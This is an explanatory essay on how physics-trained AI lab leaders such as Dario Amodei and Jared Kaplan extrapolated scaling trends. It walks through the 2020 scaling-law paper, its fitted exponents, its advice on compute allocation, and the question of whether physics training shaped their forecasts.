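# Physics-trained AI lab leaders and the extrapolation of scaling trends

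## Who are the physics-trained lab leaders, and what lines do they extend?

Several founders and senior researchers at AI laboratories took degrees in physics and moved to machine learning later. The best known are Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, and Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer. Both are associated with a forecasting method in which they measure how some quantity has changed with model size or over time, plot it so that the points fall on a straight line, and extend the line. From such lines they concluded that AI would reach human ability across most intellectual work without any great new discovery. By their own account, few others agreed at the time.

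These lab leaders extend at least two trend lines. Whether a habit learned in physics led them to a correct forecast, a lucky one or an overconfident one depends a good deal on which line they are extending and what they think follows from it.

### The people

Amodei studied physics at Caltech and then at Stanford, where he took his bachelor's degree in 2006. Accounts of his doctorate differ slightly. The Daily Princetonian's *‘Very sharp, very ambitious’* (2026) describes him as a physics Ph.D. student at Princeton, while Búsqueda's *Dario Amodei, líder de Anthropic*, a Spanish version of a Financial Times interview, gives the field as biophysics and computational neuroscience. Either label is defensible, because his 2011 thesis was about recording the electrical activity of whole networks of neurons, and one of his two advisers, William Bialek, is a physicist. Amodei says in Amodei and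 Midha (2023), *Improving AI*, that he chose neuroscience because a brain was the nearest thing to an intelligence that he could study. The Standard's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei*, an AFP profile, gives a different motive, quoting his other adviser, Michael Berry, as saying that Amodei wanted skills that might one day let him cure diseases.

After a postdoctoral post at Stanford's medical school, Amodei spent about a year working on speech recognition at the Chinese search company Baidu and about a year at Google Brain. He joined OpenAI in 2016, rose to vice president of research, and left in December 2020 to start Anthropic. Earlier, near the end of his undergraduate years, he had been reading the futurist Ray Kurzweil and studying Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles roughly every two years. Búsqueda reports that he still credits Kurzweil with the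 central idea that exponential growth in computing power would lead to human-level AI, though he finds parts of Kurzweil's book outlandish.

Kaplan was a physicist for much longer. He earned a doctorate from Harvard in 2009, and the Hertz Foundation's *Jared Kaplan, PhD* lists his thesis as *Aspects of Holography*. Holography is the proposal that a theory of gravity inside a region is equivalent to a theory without gravity on the region's boundary. He did postdoctoral work at the SLAC laboratory in California and has taught at Johns Hopkins University since 2012. In *Scaling and the Road to Human-Level AI*, a talk to young founders, Kaplan (2025) said he had moved through collider physics, cosmology and string theory and become frustrated with the pace. Friends told him that AI was becoming important, but for some time he did not believe them. He began consulting for OpenAI in 2019.

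Sam McCandlish, now Anthropic's chief architect, studied mathematics and physics at Brandeis University. He earned a doctorate in theoretical and mathematical physics from Stanford in 2017, according to Expansión's *Dario Amodei no creó Anthropic solo* (2026), and did postdoctoral research at Boston University before joining OpenAI. Tom Henighan, who also has a physics doctorate from Stanford, moved from OpenAI to Anthropic as well. All four men co-wrote the 2020 OpenAI paper on scaling laws, which much of the later forecasting builds on.

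The number of physicists among Anthropic's founders is easy to overstate. The profiles in Mint's *The seven Anthropic founders who are about to become multibillionaires* support a count of three: Amodei, Kaplan and McCandlish. The other four are a literature graduate, a college dropout, an engineer from MIT and a former journalist. Anjney Midha, an early investor, told Amodei in 2023 that four of the first seven cofounders had physics backgrounds, and Amodei did not correct him.

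Physicists also work at other AI labs. Dan Roberts earned his doctorate at MIT, was a postdoctoral researcher at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, and co-wrote a book that applies the methods of statistical physics to neural networks. He then joined OpenAI and contributed to o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. Adam Brown, a theoretical physicist at Stanford, leads a group at Google DeepMind that works on mathematics and reasoning. Neither runs a company, and Roberts does not fully share Amodei's view, as discussed below.

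The founders also have a large financial stake in the forecast. The Straits Times, in *From anti-war physicist to AI power broker*, put Anthropic's value at about $1.5 trillion on its first day as a listed company in November 2026. This stake doesn't make the forecast wrong, and Amodei held a version of it years before the company existed, but it is a reason to prefer measurements that outsiders can repeat to the founders' impressions of progress.

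### What they measure

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Kaplan gave the example of a speaker at a journal club, who is likely to use certain words and very unlikely to say "elephant."

The model's *loss* is its average error at this guessing game. For a single token, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that in fact came next. A model that gave the right token a probability of 1 in 20 has a loss of ln 20, or about 3.0, on that token. Had it said 1 in 10, the loss would be about 2.3, and had it been certain and right, zero. Over a text of N tokens the loss is

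L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token i, given all the tokens before it)

and lower is better. It cannot fall to zero on real text, since no reader, human or machine, could always know which name a novelist will pick for a minor character. Researchers call the part that no model could remove the *irreducible loss*.

*Compute* is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. It grows with the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and the amount of text the model processes. Developers pay for the chips, electricity and time this requires, so compute is also a rough measure of what they spend on training.

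Training has two phases. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text, and loss measures its prediction error. In *reinforcement learning* (RL), the model produces answers or actions, and training strengthens those that earn a reward. Kaplan explained that for early versions of Claude in 2022, the reward came from people who compared two replies and picked the better one. Developers now also use tasks that a program can check, such as code that must pass tests or math problems with a known answer. Progress in RL can be measured by the model's success rate instead of its loss.

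### Two kinds of straight line

The first kind of line is a *power law* of loss against compute. Its simplest form is L = a × C^(−α), where L is loss, C is compute, and a and α are constants that researchers fit to measurements. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log L = log a − α log C, the equation of a straight line with slope −α. The points therefore fall on a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, meaning that each equal step along an axis multiplies the quantity by the same factor.

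The second kind is an *exponential trend* in some capability over time. Kaplan's example was the *time horizon* that the evaluation organisation METR measures. This is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human takes to do the task. When Kaplan spoke in June 2025, METR had found that the horizon doubled roughly every seven months. At that rate, a horizon of h now becomes h × 2^(t/7) after t months. Only the vertical axis has to be logarithmic for the points to form a straight line.

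With made-up round numbers, suppose that each tenfold increase in compute removes a tenth of the loss, and that the time horizon starts at one hour:

| Compute (first model = 1) | Loss | Months elapsed | Time horizon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4.00 | 0 | 1 hour |
| 10 | 3.60 | 7 | 2 hours |
| 100 | 3.24 | 14 | 4 hours |
| 1,000 | 2.92 | 21 | 8 hours |

The two halves of the table show unrelated trends. Both would be straight lines on a logarithmic plot, but the left half shows diminishing returns. The first tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.40, while the third lowers it by only 0.32 and requires a hundred times as much extra compute. Halving the original loss would take nearly four million times the compute. In the right half the gains grow, from one extra hour to two, then four.

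The power law doesn't include dates. If every developer stopped buying chips tomorrow, it would still hold, but loss would stop falling. The calendar trend combines the effects of growing spending, better chips, better algorithms, more data and any new training methods introduced during the period, so extending it partly means predicting what investors and engineers will do.

An assumption about spending can join the two lines, but only partly. If developers multiply compute by four every year, they will be using about a thousand times as much after five years. By the invented power law above, loss would fall from 4.00 to 2.92, or about 6% a year. Over the same period, a seven-month doubling would take the time horizon from one hour to about 380 hours, or more than two months of full-time work. The power law does not connect a loss of 2.92 with a two-month task. It could not easily do so,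 because part of the gain in horizon comes from RL, which a formula for pretraining loss leaves out.

An audience member asked Kaplan almost this question, wanting to know why one slide showed slow progress in loss and another showed exponential growth. "I don't know", Kaplan answered, adding that METR's result was empirical. He guessed that a long task fails when the model makes a mistake it can't recover from. A model that notices and repairs one more mistake might then get twice as far before getting stuck, so a small improvement in judgment could double the length of the tasks it completes. He called this "just words" and said the measured trend was probably more interesting than his explanation. So in 2025, one of the people who discovered the loss trend had not derived the task-length trend from it.

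RL adds another kind of plot. Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), that a model's results on mathematics contests and many other tasks are "log-linear" in the length of training, meaning that each time training time is multiplied by a given factor, the score rises by about the same number of points. The plot has compute on a logarithmic axis and the score on a linear one. A score out of a hundred has a ceiling, so the line must eventually bend, whatever happens to the underlying ability.

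Amodei's favourite word is "exponential", which he generally uses for growth over calendar time. His 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* cites the progress of models in four years from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. With Patel, he described progress from a smart high school student to a smart college student to the beginnings of doctoral and professional work. These descriptions may well be fair, but they are not exponential trends in the strict sense, because a school grade is not a quantity that can double. The word does fit Anthropic's revenue, which he said in the same interview had grown about tenfold a year, though he quickly added that this could not go on forever because the world's economy is only so large. Forecasting revenue also requires assumptions about customers and competitors, as well as about what the model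 can do.

### A formula and a bet

A *scaling law* is a fitted formula that relates a model's loss to its size, data or compute. Researchers train a range of small models, fit the constants, and can then train a bigger model to check whether its loss matches the prediction. The *scaling hypothesis* is the much larger claim that more compute, data and parameters, applied to broadly known methods, will bring general and eventually human-level ability. Curve fits don't establish this claim, which is a bet on what lower loss will bring.

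The scaling law and the scaling hypothesis could each fail without the other. Loss might keep falling as the law predicts while models stay unreliable at work that anyone would pay for, which would cast doubt on the hypothesis. Or the gains from pretraining might shrink while RL on top of it keeps improving ability, which would vindicate the hypothesis in a way the original formula never described. People who work with both tend to treat evidence for the law as evidence for the hypothesis. Kaplan said that the loss trends, which he found "as precise as anything that you see in physics or astronomy", gave him and his colleagues conviction that AI would keep getting smarter in a predictable way. That conviction is the hypothesis, and the precision he describes applies only to the loss.

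Amodei has sometimes been explicit that he is betting. He told Patel that when he first saw the scaling results in 2019, he put the chance at about 50% and thought this was far higher than anyone else would go. By 2026 he put the chance of what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years at 90%.

The early form of the bet is a memo he wrote at OpenAI, "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". Its argument was that cleverness and new techniques matter much less than researchers like to think, and that only a few things matter a lot. As he listed them for Patel, they are:

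1. the amount of raw compute;
2. the quantity of data;
3. the quality of the data and the breadth of its distribution;
4. how long the model trains;
5. an objective function that can keep scaling, such as predicting the next token or reaching a goal in RL;
6. and 7. normalization and conditioning, the numerical housekeeping that keeps a large training run stable.

GPT-1 and GPT-2 illustrate the third item. GPT-1, the first model in OpenAI's series, learned from a narrow collection of literary text, and by Amodei's account it did not generalize well. GPT-2 learned from a much wider range of writing, taken from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and was the first in the series to start picking up tasks that nobody had trained it on. Amodei recalls giving it a list of house sizes and prices and watching it do a rough linear regression.

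Amodei dates the memo to 2017, but he also says that GPT-1 "had just come out" when he wrote it, and OpenAI released GPT-1 in June 2018. The date is therefore uncertain by some months. Either way, the memo came before Rich Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", which similarly argued that general methods with more computation keep beating hand-designed ones. Amodei recalled the list from memory some eight years later ("I think I listed seven of them").

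The memo's list is a claim about which inputs matter. It gives no date, and no exponent to predict how much ability each extra unit of input will add, so it is hard to prove wrong. When the industry's attention moved from pretraining to RL, Amodei could correctly say that his hypothesis had not changed, because RL objectives were on the list from the start. A critic can fairly reply that a list which includes good data, a good objective and sound numerics leaves room for quite a lot of cleverness under other names. Still, the memo would have been wrong if language models had stalled at the level of GPT-2 until somebody invented a separate method for reasoning, which some researchers at the time were trying to do.

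Roberts puts the hypothesis more harshly in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Researcher Dan Roberts on What Physics Can Teach Us About AI*, recorded shortly before he joined OpenAI: "it's just the scaling and it's not the ideas that matter". He doubted that scaling would be enough. A toddler learns to speak from a tiny fraction of the text a language model needs, and he thought closing this gap would take non-trivial ideas. He also expected the cost of ever larger models to become a practical limit at some point, and said he was joining OpenAI because he saw more leverage in going beyond scaling. Amodei agrees that the gap is a puzzle but guesses that it doesn't matter. He told Patel that pretraining may be something between human learning and human evolution, which would make one child's upbringing the wrong comparison.

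## How did the 2020 scaling paper turn measurements into a forecast?

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues measured how a language model's loss depends on its size, the amount of training text and the compute used in training. They fitted a simple formula to each relation, then extended the formulas well past their largest model to estimate how low the loss of future models would go and how a laboratory should spend a bigger budget. In his 2025 talk, Kaplan said the work began with a naive question. He had heard that big data was important, and he wanted to know how big the data should be and how much it helped.

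### What the team trained

The models were mostly Transformers, the network design behind the GPT series. The smallest had 768 parameters and the largest 1.5 billion, about the size of GPT-2. The team trained them all on WebText2, an enlarged version of GPT-2's training data with 20 million web pages and about 23 billion tokens. They set aside 660 million of these tokens as a test set, so the reported losses are for text the models had not trained on.

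Many of the other settings stayed the same from run to run. A typical model processed text in passages of 1,024 tokens and adjusted its parameters after every half a million tokens or so. It made 250,000 adjustments over 131 billion tokens, or nearly six passes through the collection. The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, rose briefly and then decayed to zero on a standard schedule.

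The team also varied the shape of the network while keeping the number of parameters fixed, and found that shape mattered little. A wide network of 6 layers came within 3% of the loss of GPT-2's 48-layer design. The type of network mattered more. LSTMs, an older design, matched Transformers on the first tokens of a passage but had higher loss on later ones. The trend also held on books, Wikipedia and general web pages, where the loss was higher than on WebText2 by a roughly constant amount.

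Kaplan and colleagues got straighter lines by excluding embeddings from their parameter counts. Embeddings are the tables that turn tokens and positions into lists of numbers. Deep and shallow networks fell on different curves when the embeddings were counted, but the curves merged when they were left out, apart from one-layer networks and some extreme shapes. Excluding them was a legitimate choice, made in large part because it gave a cleaner plot.

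### Fitting the three lines

To find the parameter law, the team trained models of many sizes on the full dataset until they had nearly stopped improving. To find the data law, they trained one model design on smaller and smaller subsets of the data and ended each run when the test loss stopped falling.

The compute law took more work to derive. The team plotted each training run's loss against the compute spent so far. Small models had the lowest loss at first, but larger ones did better as compute increased. The team fitted a line to the lower edge of all these curves, which shows the lowest loss reached with each amount of compute. They then corrected for batch size, the number of tokens a model reads before each adjustment. Smaller batches would have reached the same loss with less compute, so they estimated the minimum each run would have needed.

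The three laws are:

- L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076, with N_c ≈ 8.8 × 10^13 parameters
- L(D) = (D_c / D)^0.095, with D_c ≈ 5.4 × 10^13 tokens
- L(C) = (C_c / C)^0.050, with C_c ≈ 3.1 × 10^8 PF-days

L is the loss on the test text, N the number of parameters, D the number of tokens in the training collection, and C the corrected minimum compute. A PF-day is 8.64 × 10^19 operations, which is what a machine running at 10^15 operations a second completes in a day. Each law holds only when the other quantities are not the bottleneck. For example, more text does little for a model too small to absorb it.

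The constants N_c, D_c and C_c set the heights of the lines. Each is the value at which its formula would give a loss of 1. They have no deeper meaning, because they depend on how a developer splits text into tokens.

The team tried other curves, including logarithms, but these fitted visibly worse. They left one-layer networks out of the fits for parameters and compute because the step from one layer to two creates a bump in the plot. They also left the largest models, which had not finished training, out of the parameter fit. They report that including these points barely changes the results.

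The data law has the least evidence behind it. Its measurements span a little over two powers of ten, compared with six for the parameter law and about eight for the compute law. The smallest subset of text, about 22 million tokens, also fitted badly.

### What a small exponent costs

Multiplying compute by ten multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.050), or about 0.89, a drop of about 11%. Halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.050) = 2^20, or about a million, times the compute. By the same arithmetic, halving the loss by increasing only model size takes about 9,000 times the parameters, and by increasing only data, about 1,500 times the text.

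In absolute terms, the step from 1 to 10 PF-days removes 0.29 of loss, and the step from 1,000 to 10,000 removes 0.20.

"Predictable" here means that every tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by the same 11%, so each further 11% cut takes ten times as much compute as the one before. *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, calls this "poor but predictable scaling". It defines accuracy as 1 divided by the loss, so the compute required grows as the twentieth power of the accuracy. It also points out that the famous plots can mislead because they are cropped so that each line runs from corner to corner, although the compute axis covers many powers of ten and the loss axis only about half of one.

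The arithmetic is right, but how small the improvement looks depends partly on how it is measured. When the loss falls from 6 to 3, the probability that the model typically gives to the correct next token rises from about 1 in 400 to 1 in 20. By that measure, a million times the compute produces a twentyfold gain, which is still poor for so much compute but looks better than a doubling of accuracy.

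A company can't work out what the gain is worth from either measure. Forethought suggests that Amodei and others were impressed because training runs could grow thousands of times larger before a big company could no longer afford them, and the possible benefits were vast. The law also counts operations, not dollars. Lu (2026), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI*, argues that it has stayed useful through changes in technology partly because counting operations leaves out how hardware and software carry them out.

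In 2023 Amodei told Patel, in *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, that the loss is sometimes predictable "even to several significant figures", while specific abilities are much harder to predict. In the 2020 experiments, repeating a run with a different random start changed the loss by about 0.02. A tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by roughly ten times that amount, so the trend is easy to distinguish from the noise. But 0.02 is also about 1% of the loss, which is closer to two significant figures of precision than to several.

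The slope of the fitted line is less certain than the measured points. The compute exponent was 0.057 before the batch-size correction and 0.050 after it, and a separate derivation from the shape of the training curves gave 0.054. These lines would be hard to tell apart on a plot, but halving the loss takes about 190,000 times the compute if the exponent is 0.057 and about a million times if it is 0.050. An error in the slope that is barely visible within the measured range grows with every power of ten beyond it.

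Kaplan and colleagues compared their formulas to the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas without following its molecules. Physicists also have a molecular theory that explains why the gas law holds and when it fails. The team had no such theory for their scaling laws, and wrote that "it's difficult to determine in what circumstances they can be trusted". They also left open whether a lower loss would improve performance on useful language tasks.

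### How to spend a larger budget

The forecast with the most immediate consequences was about how to divide additional compute between a larger model and more text. The team concluded that the best model size grows as C^0.73, where C is compute, and the amount of text only as C^0.27. A laboratory with ten times the compute should therefore train a model about 5.4 times as large on about 1.9 times as much text.

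The reasoning starts from a formula for the loss partway through training:

L(N, S) = (N_c / N)^0.077 + (S_c / S)^0.76

Here S is the number of times the model has adjusted its parameters, and S_c is another fitted constant. The exponent for N differs slightly from 0.076 because it comes from a separate fit. The first term is the loss that a model of size N would reach with unlimited training. The second term is the loss added by stopping early.

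Training takes about six operations per parameter for every token, so on a fixed compute budget, a larger model trains on fewer tokens. The penalty for stopping early shrinks quickly with more training because its exponent is large, while the loss term for size shrinks slowly as the model grows. The best use of the budget is therefore to train just long enough to make the penalty small and use the rest for a larger model. By calculus, the best stopping point is where the penalty is 0.077/0.76, or about 10%, of the size term.

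The team concluded that developers should stop training while the loss is still about 10% above the level the model would eventually reach. They assumed that researchers typically trained to within about 2% of that level. Compared with that practice, the team's recipe used 2.7 times as many parameters and 7.7 times fewer training updates, and it reached the same loss with 65% less compute.

A survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), notes that this advice seems at first to contradict the scaling laws. The exponent for data (0.095) is larger than the one for parameters (0.076), so adding text ought to help more than adding parameters. But the data law describes how much distinct text helps when training time is unlimited, while splitting a compute budget has to account for the compute each extra token uses. The team had also found that larger models learn more from each token.

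OpenAI acted on the forecast within months. In May 2020, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues) presented GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier model that uses all its parameters on every token. Brown, Mann and colleagues cited the smooth loss trend and reasoned that the ability to pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt might grow with scale too. They trained GPT-3 to test that guess.

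OpenAI made GPT-3 smaller than the 2020 formula recommended and trained it on more text. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists GPT-3's training compute as 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 3,600 PF-days. At that budget, the formula gives a best size between 300 and 500 billion parameters, depending on the batch-size correction. By the team's own estimate, a model at 0.6 times the best size needs only about 20% more compute to reach the same loss.

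Other laboratories then built models much larger than GPT-3 without training them on more text. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) lists Megatron-Turing NLG, with 530 billion parameters and 270 billion tokens, and Gopher, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, the same number of tokens as GPT-3. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind revised the 0.73 exponent sharply downward, which meant that the models of this period were too large for the amount of text they were trained on.

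### Where two of the lines cross

The 2020 paper also contains a prediction of its own failure. It comes from combining the compute law with the advice on text.

Under that advice, the amount of text grows as C^0.27. The data law has the loss falling as D^(−0.095), so a model limited by its text improves only as C^(−0.026). The compute law has the loss falling faster, as C^(−0.050). But the data law sets a limit, because it gives the lowest loss that any model could reach with that much text, however large the model. A line that falls faster must eventually drop below the limit. The constants in the paper's appendix give these values:

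| Compute (PF-days) | Text under the advice (tokens) | Loss from the compute law | Lowest loss the data law allows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20 billion | 2.66 | 2.12 |
| 100 | 69 billion | 2.11 | 1.88 |
| 10,000 | 240 billion | 1.68 | 1.67 |
| 1,000,000 | 830 billion | 1.33 | 1.49 |

The last row is a contradiction, so at least one of the formulas has to break down before that point. Kaplan and colleagues put the crossing at about 10,000 PF-days, a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and a loss of 1.7. They warned that these numbers could be off by a factor of ten in either direction, so the table's 240 billion tokens is consistent with their trillion. The estimate is sensitive to the starting amount of data, which is 40 billion tokens at 1 PF-day in the paper's main text but 20 billion in its appendix. With the larger figure, the lines cross near 100,000 PF-days.

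The team then conjectured that the crossing might mark the point where a model has extracted all the reliable information that text contains. The loss at the crossing, about 1.7, would then be a rough estimate of the irreducible loss of written language. A model at that level would be about as uncertain as someone choosing among five or six equally likely tokens. If the conjecture were right, larger Transformers would stop improving at predicting text at around a trillion parameters.

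A plainer explanation is that any two straight lines with different slopes cross somewhere. Where these two cross also depends on the advice about how fast text should grow with compute. If a laboratory let its text grow as the square root of compute, the limit from the data law would fall as C^(−0.048), almost parallel to the compute law, and the crossing would move out of practical reach. Because the crossing shifts so far with a developer's choices, it is a doubtful measure of a property of language.

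The team thought the crossing was "still many orders of magnitude away". Four months later, GPT-3 had used more than a third of the compute estimated for it. In 2022, Google's PaLM passed the central estimate, but not its upper margin, with about 29,000 PF-days of compute, based on the 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP listed in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*.

### Adding a floor to the law

A pure power law leaves out the irreducible loss, so with enough compute it gives a loss as close to zero as anyone likes. In October 2020, many of the same researchers published a follow-up that dealt with this. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, trained Transformers on images, video, pictures paired with captions, and mathematics problems, and fitted the formula

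L(x) = L∞ + (x₀ / x)^α

where x is model size or compute, and x₀ and α are fitted constants. L∞ is the irreducible loss. The other term is the reducible loss, which more scale can still remove. Under the assumption that an infinitely large model with infinite data would match the data perfectly, L∞ estimates the randomness of the data itself, and the reducible loss measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones.

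With a floor in the formula, the total loss no longer falls by the same percentage with each tenfold increase in compute. For the smallest images, shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels, the compute exponent is 0.19, so each tenfold increase removes about 35% of the reducible loss. But between 0.01 and 0.1 PF-days the total loss falls only from 3.21 to 3.18, because nearly all of the remaining loss is the floor. A plot of total loss therefore bends, as if scaling were running out, and subtracting the floor makes it straight again.

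The team found some evidence that a model can keep getting more useful after its loss curve flattens, at least for pictures. They took models that had learned to predict images of 32 by 32 pixels and trained them further to name the object in a picture. Above about 10 million parameters, the models' prediction loss was close to its floor, but their classification error kept falling along a power law as model size grew.

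The small images also let the team follow a scaling law almost down to the lowest possible loss, which was about 600 nats per image (a nat is the unit of loss used throughout). Models with about a billion parameters came within a few nats of it. The same kind of fit gives the compute needed to come within one nat of the lowest possible loss at each image size: about 1,900 PF-days at 8 by 8 pixels, 1.7 × 10^10 at 16 by 16, and 2.7 × 10^26 at 32 by 32. The 32 by 32 figure is a definite forecast, but it requires too much compute for anyone ever to check it.

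A fitted floor is not always a property of the data. A math problem has one right answer, so its true irreducible loss is zero. But Henighan and colleagues found floors above zero on problems harder than those in training. The floor was 0.28 when they fitted loss against model size and 0.14 when they fitted it against compute. These floors reflect training on easier problems. Models of different sizes with the same training loss did about equally well on the harder problems, so size helped only by lowering the training loss.

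The best model size again grew as roughly C^0.7 in every domain, with exponents from 0.64 to 0.75. The team took this as broad support for the earlier advice. The support is weaker than it looks because the same group used the same design and similar training procedures throughout, so an error in the procedure could show up in every domain. The team cautioned that they had not yet trained models at the scale where their advice would call for far fewer tokens than parameters.

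They also returned to the crossing lines, this time with images, and the lines still crossed even with the irreducible loss subtracted. This counts against the idea that the crossing marks that loss. Their new hypothesis, which they had not tested, was that training becomes more efficient as models grow, until a model learns all it can from the data in a single pass. The compute line would then bend and follow the slower data line. Progress would continue past the crossing at a lower rate, and the best balance between model size and amount of text might change.

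The formula with a floor has since become standard. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, uses it as the basic definition of a scaling law and treats it as a local empirical model because the slope can differ between experimental settings. For language, however, Henighan and colleagues could not find the floor. Even with data from GPT-3, the best fit was a pure power law with an exponent of 0.048, close to the original 0.050. A curve far above its floor looks like a pure power law, so the 2020 measurements could not show how much further the loss on text could fall.

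## Did physics training draw them to straight lines?

Kaplan credits his physics training for his approach to scaling, while Amodei mostly credits his first job in AI. Physics might explain why these people measured progress as a curve with a definite formula, or why they believed the curve would continue when most of their colleagues did not, without explaining both.

### What Kaplan took from physics

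In his 2025 talk, Kaplan said that physicists learn to look at the big picture and "ask really dumb things". His interviewer suggested that a physicist might spot scaling trends after seeing so many exponentials in nature. Kaplan instead credited looking for the largest trends and then making them as precise as possible. He recalled that when brilliant AI researchers told him learning converges exponentially, he would ask whether they were sure, and whether it could be a power law or a quadratic.

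Whether errors fall exponentially or as a power law makes a large difference to a forecast. As an invented example, suppose a model gets 8% of test items wrong after one unit of training data and 4% wrong after two. If errors fall exponentially, each extra unit halves them, and the error rate after eight units is about 0.06%. If they follow a power law, each doubling of the data halves them, and the rate after eight units is 1%. The two curves agree at both measured points but differ by a factor of 16 at eight units.

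Researchers also needed precise measurements of the slope to tell whether a new method had improved it. Kaplan called a better slope the "holy grail" of scaling research, because a lab that found one would gain more than its rivals each time it added compute.

Kaplan made only modest claims for the usefulness of physics knowledge itself. He said he had not literally applied quantum field theory to AI, though it had been useful to treat a network's matrices as very large, an approximation that physicists know well. In Nature and Science Podcast's *Looking Back at AI Scaling with Anthropic Co-Founder Jared Kaplan* (2023), he again likened scaling laws to the physics of gases, suggesting that large networks trained on large datasets behave consistently because the average of a great many random events hardly varies. He said that changing the inputs and looking for a formula that captures the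 result was very much a physicist's way of thinking.

Other physicists who moved to AI make similar comparisons. *My infant year as an AI researcher*, an essay by a theoretical physicist who joined Anthropic in 2024 and left a year later, compares the field to the study of heat in the 17th century, when experimenters established Boyle's law without knowing what heat was. Boyle's law is itself a power law, since the pressure of a gas at a fixed temperature varies as its volume to the power −1. Roberts took the comparison further in his interview with Sequoia Capital. He expects the statistical methods that account for the gas laws to explain a network's overall behaviour from its individual parameters.

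So there is decent first-hand evidence that physics shaped how Kaplan asked the question. Amodei, by contrast, used physics to explain a trend he had already noticed. He told Patel in 2023 that one doesn't expect to see such predictable numbers outside physics. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, from November 2024, he suggested a reason for the smoothness, based on a kind of electrical noise whose power falls in inverse proportion to its frequency. Language might have a similar distribution of patterns. A few are very common, such as the word "the" and the basic order of nouns and verbs, followed by a long tail of rarer ones, such as the way a theme runs through a paragraph. A small network learns only the common patterns, and larger networks learn more of the rare ones. If the tail thins out smoothly, performance improves smoothly as networks grow.

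Amodei called this "pure speculation" and said he knew much less physics than some of his colleagues. His example, the thermal noise in a resistor, was also slightly wrong. Thermal noise is nearly uniform across frequencies, and the kind of noise he had in mind has other causes. This matters little to the idea about language, but it suggests that he was looking for an analogy rather than reporting how he had originally reasoned.

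### What Amodei learned at Baidu

When Amodei joined Baidu's speech recognition group in late 2014, he was new to AI. His task was to make the best system he could, with plenty of data and GPUs, the chips used for training. He told Patel that he tried the simplest experiments. He added layers to the network, trained it for longer, and fed it new recordings so that it repeated the old ones less often. The results improved very consistently, a discovery he called "almost like beginner's luck". He thought the job had helped him see this, because a postdoc in his place would have had to make a mark by inventing something clever.

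Turning these dials required no physics and little precision. Amodei said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that he "didn't measure things precisely in those days" and had only an informal sense of the trend. His team may have been a little more precise than that suggests. *Deep Speech 2*, a 2015 paper he co-wrote on the team's system, reported that the rate of wrongly transcribed words fell by about 40% with each tenfold increase in training audio.

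Amodei at first assumed that the pattern was peculiar to speech. Then Ilya Sutskever, whom he met shortly before Sutskever co-founded OpenAI, told him that the models "just want to learn". Amodei took this to mean that the pattern was general. Over the next few years he saw it in systems that played the video game Dota and in robotics. Many people treated robotics as a counterexample because data were scarce, but Amodei thought the pattern held within the data researchers had.

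Patel pointed out that many people knew how well these systems worked on speech and games, yet very few extrapolated to general intelligence. He asked what was different about Amodei, who replied, "I genuinely don't know". Amodei said other people were concentrating on the problem in front of them, whereas he had become obsessed with scaling, and "it may just have been random". He didn't mention his physics degree, as he probably would have if he thought it was the reason.

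Amodei's early reading of Kurzweil and his interest in Moore's law seem a likelier source of a taste for exponential trends than his physics training, and Kurzweil studied computer science and literature, not physics. In a 2023 appearance with Midha, Amodei said this reading had made him feel AI "was really going to go somewhere", but the same year he told Patel that AI looked far away when he read Kurzweil, around 2005. He may well have thought both, if he expected AI to arrive but not soon.

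Kaplan's career also counts against a simple link between physics and belief in AI. According to the Hertz Foundation, he spent his first 15 years as an academic theoretical physicist. He was sceptical of AI for most of that time. He recalled that researchers had been working on it for 50 years and that the methods he had heard of as a student didn't excite him. If his physics training led him to extrapolate progress in AI, it did so only after many years. In *Building Anthropic*, a conversation among the company's founders that Anthropic published, Amodei remembers showing Kaplan one result after another until Kaplan agreed that the models were very general. Kaplan says he changed fields because he got bored and wanted to spend more time with his friends.

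### Why Anthropic hired physicists

Anthropic deliberately recruited physicists, but Amodei explained this by their talent, not by anything to do with trend lines. He told Midha that it takes years to learn enough to do groundbreaking work in a mature field such as biology, but that in a young or fast-moving field, talented generalists can often outperform people with long experience, and prior knowledge may even be a handicap. Several of the founders were physicists, so they saw physics as one pool of people with "a lot of raw talent". He said the company had hired a number of them and had statistics showing that this worked, but he gave no figures and no comparison with, say, mathematicians hired for the same reason.

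Physicists also had ordinary career reasons to move to AI. Roberts told Sequoia Capital that the influx reflected aptitude, coincidence and herd behaviour. Physicists who left academia used to go into quantitative finance and later into data science, and machine learning then offered them research that felt a lot like physics. He had also heard physicists wonder, half seriously, whether the fastest way to answer a question in physics was to build an AI that could answer it. *My infant year as an AI researcher*, written by a physicist, says that theoretical physics had lacked new experiments for many years and that AI offered young people more chances. These motives would have drawn physicists to AI labs even if none of them had believed in scaling.

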